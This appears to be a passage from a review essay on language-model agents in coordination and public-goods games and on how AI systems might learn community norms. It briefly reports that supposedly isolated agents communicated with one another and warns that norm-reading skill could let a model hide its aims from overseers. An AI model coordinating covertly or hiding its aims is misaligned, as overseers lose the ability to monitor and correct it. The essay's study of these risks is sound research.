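| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Claude's 21% is close to the quarter that was enough in the human naming experiment, but the tipping point differed across models and conventions. In Llama 3, one stubborn copy in 48 could overturn Q, while overturning M took six. A Llama 3.1 population that began with everyone choosing Q abandoned it without any outside pressure. In Llama 2, stubborn copies had to make up two-thirds of the population to overturn M. Anyone protecting such a population from manipulation would need to know both which model it used and which convention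 it held.

### Whether the models were negotiating

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that these populations had merely reproduced a famous experiment described in their training data. Memorization could well explain why the models copied a successful letter, but it is hard to see how it could explain why they favored M over Q. Ashery and colleagues also found biased outcomes when they replaced the letters with random character strings and reworded the instructions.

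Models can also agree without negotiating if they already share a preference. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar naming game with smaller open models and at first found that they agreed because every copy saw the names in the same order, which led them to prefer the same ones. When each copy got its own order, seven of eight models still reached a convention but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached one reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for every copy at every interaction, so list order can't explain their result.

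### Paying to punish or reward

In the naming game, a mismatch hurts both players equally. Public-goods games pose the harder problem of free riders, whom somebody has to choose to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models in early 2025 with such a game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every copy joined a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

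If all seven joined that group and contributed everything, each would get 32 tokens from the fund. A lone free rider would end up with about 47, a gain of 15. If the other six each spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18, making free riding unprofitable.

| | Average contribution | Share contributing 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | near zero by the end | 1.66 |
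| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. One o1-mini copy explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, since its group had no way to enforce cooperation. It had chosen that group, as o1-mini copies did 72% of the time.

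Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reasonably conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily produce cooperation, but the title's stronger suggestion that reasoning corrupts is doubtful. Contributions by o3-mini rose with the amount of reasoning, although the highest setting was run only once. Affonso's later figures are a better test because they include two models with reasoning switched on and off. Cooperation hardly changed in Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.3% with reasoning and 39.8% without) or in Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5% and 28.5%). The low contributions in 2025 probably had more to do with how OpenAI had trained those models than with reasoning itself.

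Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment did the opposite. In this game a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total, so groups that relied on rewards wasted less. Several models also had no free riders to punish. But a group that relies on rewards has to keep paying them, while a threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as everyone complies. Each model played only with copies of itself, so these games don't show how the more generous models would have treated a determined free rider.

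Later studies found that the option to punish often failed to raise cooperation among language models as it does among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model from 2024, play the public-goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used in 16 cities. Without punishment, human contributions tend to decline over ten rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose. The models also kept contributing when Teo told them which round was the last. Adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. In Bin Tareaf's tests, punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models, whereas it had not clearly lowered them in any of the 16 cities.

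Punishment can work among models, though. *Bias Cascade* (November 2026) describes a simulation in which early punishment raised contributions, which then stayed higher without further punishment, as they should when a threat is credible. The model had predicted that punishment would raise contributions. This prediction may reflect an understanding of deterrence or just familiarity with the experiment's expected result.

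### Remembered games and real tasks

One way to test whether a model understands a game or only remembers it is to change the game so that the well-known answer is no longer the best one. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. In the altered version the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have accepted only offers above 40. Only one of the twelve models set its limit there, and it was the only one whose developers had trained it to reason at length. Two moved their limit part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no clear limit. Models that fail this test may give humanlike answers in the ordinary game without responding to its incentives.

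Irrelevant details can also change the results. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the models selfish personalities, shifted it in 56 of 111. Bin Tareaf concludes that the formation of conventions is the only robust finding and that none of the results yet transfers to people. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may behave more consistently.

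There is little evidence from real tasks. Aharon and colleagues gave models maps from 65 searches for missing hikers and asked them to guess where each hiker was found. Prompting the models to look for conspicuous places reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in cases where the hiker had ended up near one. It did not reliably help in the other cases, and a search team can't know in advance which kind of case it is facing.

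Unlike the agents in these games, deployed agents may work with different models, receive no list of payoffs, or find ways to talk when nobody intended them to. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Agents that can talk may settle on outcomes that none would have reached by guessing, and may agree on whom to punish.

Repeating the games with each new model can still reveal changes that a developer had not noticed. A business that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would have switched from a model that cooperated half the time to one that cooperated about one time in sixteen. The successors to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 released since early 2026 may differ from them just as much, in either direction.

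## How AI systems could follow a community's norms

An AI agent that works for people will join communities whose norms nobody has fully written down, so it will have to learn them. It could learn from what people do, what they punish or what they say, or it could try to work out what they would endorse on reflection. These mostly agree in a candid community, but they diverge when people misrepresent their views under social pressure, which is called preference falsification. An AI that then relies on the wrong one may help sustain a harmful norm.

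### Four things an AI could learn

Suppose a town of 100 adults looks down on anyone who sees a therapist, and a resident who has felt hopeless for months asks an AI assistant what to do.

| What the assistant goes by | The facts in the town | Its advice |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | 40 have seen a therapist, all secretly and in another town | Go, but don't let anyone find out |
| What people punish | 75 would avoid anyone known to have gone | Don't risk it |
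| What people say | 90 say therapy is for weak people | Pull yourself together |
| What people would endorse on reflection | 20 would keep the stigma after hearing the medical evidence and one another's real views | Go |

In practice the assistant would have trouble filling in this table. The 40 visits are secret, so it would appear to the assistant that nobody goes. Visible behaviour, punishment and talk would then all support the same conclusion, because of the norm that is hurting the resident. The assistant would also see little punishment, because hardly anyone gets caught.

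Reflective endorsement is also different from private opinion. People in a town may privately hold a prejudice that most of them would give up if they had to defend it. No one can observe what people would endorse after reflection, so an AI has to estimate it, and the estimate may depend more on the AI's developer than on the town.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers one way to make the estimate. Contractualism judges a rule by whether the people it affects would agree to it. Working this out each time takes a lot of effort, so people store the results as rules. An AI that understood where a rule came from could reconsider the underlying bargain when circumstances changed. For example, it could recognize that an "emergency vehicles only" sign no longer matters once the emergency is over. In the town, a simulated bargain would presumably drop the stigma,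 but only if the assistant knew what residents really wanted. If it relied on what they said, 90 of the 100 simulated bargainers would defend the stigma.

Even a perfect estimate doesn't settle what the resident should do this week, because 75 neighbours would still avoid them. The assistant needs to know about punishment to warn the resident, and about reflective opinion to judge whether the norm deserves support. It can treat the punishment as a fact about the town without taking it as an instruction.

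### Rules with no direct use

Early researchers on this problem asked why communities enforce so many rules that seem to do nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, describe the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season the men carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a fire, though smoking them doesn't seem to improve the arrow. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. An AI that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly would drop the dark feathers and break a norm.

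The three researchers call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't, though they add that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of an outsider and the other as a bystander. The outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher, someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

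Silly rules are useful because they provide that information. Suppose that 60% of members punish, and that a newcomer correctly expects this but is only as confident as two earlier meetings would justify. If the first partner turns out not to punish, which happens 40% of the time, the newcomer's estimate drops to 40% and leaving looks sensible. With nine silly rules added for every important one, the newcomer meets ten partners in the same period, and the estimate ends up below 50% only about 17% of the time.

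Simulated groups of 100 behaved as this suggests. When members had lost confidence without good reason, about 75% of the groups with nine silly rules for each important one survived for 250 periods, with 50 members left on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members actually punished, so that everyone was better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. But silly rules are a burden when members already know how many people punish. If signalling a willingness to punish lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 each time, the punisher loses 0.2 over the ten meetings that accompany each important one. That is as much as the average victim gains from an important meeting, and groups in this position collapsed quickly.

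Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that when an AI system can't keep all of a community's rules, it should keep the important ones and compromise on the silly ones. A system that treats every enforced rule as equally important will compromise on all of them equally. Distinguishing the two kinds of rule works well in the town, because one person's therapy takes nothing from anyone else, so the stigma against it counts as silly. The assistant should stop following the stigma when compliance would seriously harm the resident.

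The model's definition of an important norm works badly for harmful norms that have beneficiaries, because it depends on whether compliance benefits somebody else and doesn't subtract what the person who complies loses. When a black passenger gave up a seat under Jim Crow, a white passenger directly gained one, so the definition makes that rule important.

The researchers also leave open whether AI systems should help enforce silly rules. If thousands of self-driving cars ignore them, human drivers may lose a way to tell how well their neighbours enforce the rules that matter. But an assistant that joined in shunning people for seeing a therapist would make a norm that most of the town would drop look more widely supported.

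### Agents that learn from punishment

The next studies used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 12 agents, eight at a time, to gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for an agent to learn which colour was poisonous.

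Agents could also zap each other, which took 20 points from the zapper and 35 from the target. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared a different colour to the others, and any agent that then zapped the offender received a reward of 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other populations had this taboo and a second one against eating a harmless berry.

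Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with two taboos avoided it better than those with one, because they got more practice at punishing and being punished, and they were also less likely to go back to zapping agents that had done nothing wrong. But each justified zap still lost the group a net 20 points, and the second taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reaches the same general conclusion.

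The experiment left out two of the hardest parts of the problem. The researchers supplied the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so no agent had a reason to leave punishment to others. The agents also could tell a useful taboo from a useless one only by discovering the poison themselves. If the second taboo had covered an antidote, they would have had the same incentive to punish anyone who ate it.

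In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents had to work out for themselves what the group disapproved of. Every agent could see a record of all the zaps, and of the occasions when an agent could have zapped another but didn't. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict what the group would punish. The agent earned a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty for zapping otherwise.

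In one game, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. The more of the field a colour occupied, the faster it grew, so the group did best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half got twice as much from green. Agents with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more reward. But some populations settled on blue, which nobody preferred. Switching to red would have doubled the value of each berry for half the agents without lowering it for the rest. However, an agent that planted a different colour risked punishment, so these populations had reached a small evil Schelling point.

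The agents could arrive at a norm by accident. If they happened to plant a lot of blue early on while punishing those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to approve of blue. Agents also zapped rivals to get at food, and the record didn't include the reason for each zap, so other agents could learn what to condemn from a selfish attack. People in a human community that learned its norms the same way could likewise learn what to condemn from a false accusation.

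The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning after a while. When they let learning continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, earnings rose and then fell, possibly because nobody punishes a behaviour once it has disappeared, so the classifier stops classifying it as forbidden. Freezing the classifier preserves a useful norm, but it also prevents an agent from detecting a change in what its group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

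### Language models as newcomers

Unlike those agents, which started out knowing nothing, language models already know a great deal about human customs, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a local norm or already knew it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 48 arbitrary rules, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble".

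The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions. Two copies of GPT-5 nano shared their reasoning with it only if its message followed the secret rule, and otherwise replied "No response." A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates hardly ever learned the rule, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Results improved a lot when they added a separate step that edited each message to fit the community's norms, though the results varied with the model and the kind of rule.

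The researchers then gave individual members harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as always including a particular symbol. The models had the evidence to tell a habit from a rule, because a member without the habit still got replies. They copied the habits anyway, and the models that followed the rule best tended to copy the most. One model's description of the norm listed the required symbol and three irrelevant habits. Copying was reduced but not eliminated in versions designed to pay attention to which messages the members had refused to answer.

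Copying everything is reasonable when it takes no effort and exclusion is harmful. The researchers therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Preschool children in a similar position copy fewer pointless actions, but the models mostly didn't. For the strongest editor, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and success at following the rule both fell by more than half.

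An assistant with this weakness would probably overestimate how much a community forbids. If nobody in the town mentions therapy, it might treat the silence as a rule. Exaggerated beliefs like this about what others condemn sustain pluralistic ignorance. But a model that read punishment perfectly would still learn the stigma, only more accurately. Wynn and colleagues also warn that skill at reading punishment could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier. Their newcomer follows a rule it has no reason to believe in because the group rewards compliance. That is harmless when the rule is about the word "brimble", but a model could use the same skill to hide its aims from the people overseeing it.

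### Appropriateness and institutions

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader account of what an AI should learn. It defines a sanction as anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval, and calls a behaviour normative if a customary pattern of sanctions, shared among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Norms can be explicit, like laws, or implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation. Appropriate behaviour also depends on the setting, so a system that helps to write comedy should behave differently from one that answers customers' complaints.

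The theory holds that people mostly decide what is appropriate by completing patterns, much as a language model predicts the next word. Leibo and colleagues are therefore fairly optimistic about AI's grasp of ordinary norms. Ten years ago, researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not phones. Language models can already make this distinction, and their failures look more like departures from the role they are supposed to play.

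Leibo and colleagues are much less optimistic about finding out what everyone would endorse on reflection. That project assumes that people share a deep objective and that their disagreements are misunderstandings. Leibo and colleagues think that some disagreements are real and no argument will remove them, and that people can live together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. An AI built to serve society's "true" values might impose one group's values on the rest.

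This is a good objection to an AI that overrides a community's norms whenever its own judgement differs, but the theory gives little protection against harmful norms. Under its definition, the stigma in the town is a norm, so seeing a therapist is inappropriate. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. They also hold that no individual can change what is appropriate among strangers, though deliberate collective action can. An assistant that accepted this could help residents find one another and act together, which is more useful than enforcing the norm and also less presumptuous than ignoring it.

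The theory also suggests that safety depends on institutions among AI agents as well as on each model's values. If people live together more by handling conflict than by sharing goals, groups of agents may also need ways to handle conflict. Testing one model at a time would not be enough, since copies of a model that individually have no preference can still settle on a biased convention as a group. A group of agents might need a record of who punished whom and for what, and a way to challenge rules.

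Vinitsky and colleagues' public record of sanctions is a primitive way for AI systems to follow a community's norms. They imagine human drivers and self-driving cars sanctioning each other through the same channels, such as honking or leaving one-star reviews. In their pollution game, agents that could learn only from punishments they witnessed earned less than agents with the full record, but more than agents without classifiers. A public record would also let outsiders see which norms the agents were enforcing.

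Institutions can make a harmful norm worse, because an organised authority can enforce it more thoroughly than neighbours acting separately can. Voting is a particular problem among AI agents because, if agents are easy to copy, whoever runs the most copies can decide the result. A record that outsiders can inspect and a right of appeal to humans therefore look safer than majority rule.

### Training on insincere opinions

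A model learns many of its norms from text before it joins any community. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes researchers who used a collection of children's stories to bias a learning agent towards acceptable behaviour. Even stories that are ten or twenty years old may reflect norms that people have since abandoned. A robot that can't discard those norms quickly may help perpetuate them.

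Even new text can mislead. Suppose that 80 of the town's 100 adults privately reject the stigma and 20 support it. Ten of the supporters write in its favour. Ten of the 80 who reject it do the same to look sincere, and two dare to write against it. A model trained on this text would learn from 20 statements for the stigma and two against, so 91% of the statements would support a norm that 80% of the adults reject. If the developer then asked residents to rate the model's answers, and they feared that someone could trace their ratings, the same pressure would distort the training again.

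More data from the same source would not correct the error. Anonymous ratings would help, as would surveys designed to protect respondents, like the Saudi one about women working outside the home. A developer could use the Saudi results as a test by asking a model to predict both the men's own views and their guesses about other men. If the model reproduced the guesses when asked for the men's own views, it would have learned the public impression instead of the private opinion.

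People may ask an AI assistant what others think. If it told the town's residents that 91% supported the stigma, it would confirm their mistake. If it correctly told all of them that 80% rejected the stigma, some might become readier to act on their private views, as happened with the Saudi surveys. But if it wrongly told someone that others privately agreed with them, that person could speak up and lose their friends. An assistant should therefore be more cautious about private opinions it has inferred than about ones somebody has measured.

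Written principles are another possible safeguard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, which contrasts clear rules with judgment. Rules are predictable and easy to check, but they can lead to bad outcomes in situations their writers did not foresee. Judgment can adapt, and the paper describes it as more robust, in principle, when norms change. However, a model's judgment comes partly from the same insincere text. A short rule that no local custom can override, such as never discouraging someone from getting medical help, might protect the resident better. Like other categorical norms, it would also let everyone know in advance what the assistant will do.

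### Schelling goodness

Andrew Critch proposes looking for norms that do not depend on any one community's opinions. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch turns a moral question into a coordination game. Everyone in a population separately answers a question with a fixed set of answers, and it is common knowledge that each person is trying to give the most common answer. The answer most of them would give is the Schelling answer for that population.

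As in the number-matching puzzle, trying to match can produce agreement even on a vague question, such as whether Asia is big.

Critch then broadens the population to include every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no history and know little about one another except that their civilisations have survived and grown. They must call a behaviour either good or bad. "Bad" means only that there is some objection to the behaviour, and other considerations may outweigh that objection.

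The main example is stealing, which Critch defines broadly as taking resources from an agent capable of coordination, without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anything with plans and an internal structure needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them, so most successful civilisations would develop some norm against stealing.
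2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that openly holds stealing to be good, because each part would have to spend heavily on guarding itself against the others.
3. Very different minds could easily notice this difference between the two norms.
4. Each respondent expects the others to notice it too, which makes "bad" the focal point.
5. "Bad" is therefore the answer that most respondents would give.

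The conclusion is a prediction about what respondents would say in a hypothetical game. It does not show that stealing is bad or that anyone refrains from it. A civilisation could recognise the answer without endorsing it, or endorse it and still steal. Simple arguments can also lead to wrong guesses about the focal answer. In one of Critch's examples, 20% of the population calls something bad for an obvious reason, 10% calls it good for another obvious reason, and 70% calls it good for a reason too hard for us to follow. We might wrongly guess that the focal answer is "bad".

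Critch suspects that norms of this kind would be easier to teach to AI than arbitrary ones, but doesn't argue for this. The essay does argue that AIs and people who follow widely recognisable norms will find it easier to cooperate with strangers. One reader asked why anyone should follow such norms instead of their own considered morality. Critch replied that the norms are one thing to consider and need not override everything else.

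### Whether the answer depends on human circumstances

Several readers thought the argument depended on unstated facts about human society. Wei Dai pointed out that people who use AI coding agents terminate them and take back their resources all the time. If a whole civilisation worked this way, with countless agents all serving one superintelligence, it might see nothing wrong with taking resources without permission, since waiting for permission is often wasteful, or the question might never come up. On this view, stealing is a moral issue for humans because their values differ and they have no technology for aligning them. Humans also gain relatively little by seizing resources, because they can't create a loyal agent to make full use of them.

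Critch answered by asking how often the user intervenes. If the user intervenes after more than half of the words an agent produces, it makes more sense to treat the two as one larger agent, and then nobody is stealing. If the user rarely intervenes, something must explain why they usually leave the agent alone. Wei Dai thought this missed the main point, that other civilisations might not find the question worth asking. Critch replied that the question and the wish to agree are premises of the game, not assumptions about real civilisations.

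That reply preserves the definition but makes the result less useful. If most civilisations never ask about stealing, we could correctly predict what they would say if asked and still know little about the norms they enforce. The prediction would also give us little reason to expect them to trust someone who follows the norm.

Another reader objected to how the question was framed. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that stealing is bad but consider the question unnatural, because it combines theft from one's own group with theft from others. If it asked about each separately, it might get the answer "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. Critch replied that groups are themselves members of larger groups, which also do better when their members trade than when they rob each other. A norm that works at every scale has an advantage when the population includes very large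 civilisations. Critch conceded that within some human groups the Schelling answer is as the reader described.

Even a simple focal point can depend on which population is considered. A Parisian reader said that the natural meeting place in Paris was the square in front of Notre-Dame, and only later realised that most people would choose the Eiffel Tower. The reader then asked Google's Gemini, and its answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. One informal trial doesn't prove much, but it suggests that when a model is asked for "the" focal point, the language of the question may silently determine which population its answer reflects.

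A matching game, in which people try to give the same answer as everyone else, is a good way to find out which norms a local community publicly recognises. But an assistant should distrust those norms when people misrepresent their preferences in public (preference falsification), because the shared answer may be a harmful norm. Critch recalls communities in which anyone trying to match the others on a survey would have said that premarital sex was bad, although most people were having it. The residents of the imaginary town would likewise agree that therapy is for weak people.

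Using the cosmic population avoids this problem by removing local history, but most harmful norms are local. To ask alien civilisations about the stigma against seeing a therapist, someone would have to restate it in general terms, and the answer may depend on the wording. The answer to "Is it bad to punish a member for getting repaired?" is probably yes. The answer to "Is it bad to discourage members from revealing a weakness?" is much less clear, though both questions describe the stigma fairly. Critch acknowledges a similar difficulty with punishing a man for a loving relationship with another man. Critch guesses that the cosmic answer would condemn the punishment, but says the argument is more complicated than the one about stealing because it involves human biology and history.

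The method also may not protect victims who have no power. One reader suggested that the cosmic answer to "Is it good to exploit beings who can't resist?" would be "good". Critch disagreed, because anyone might become powerless one day and would want a norm of mercy as insurance. That argument is reasonable for beings who could change places, but it is weaker when the powerful are confident that they will never lose power, as the majority in a community with a permanent scapegoat may be.
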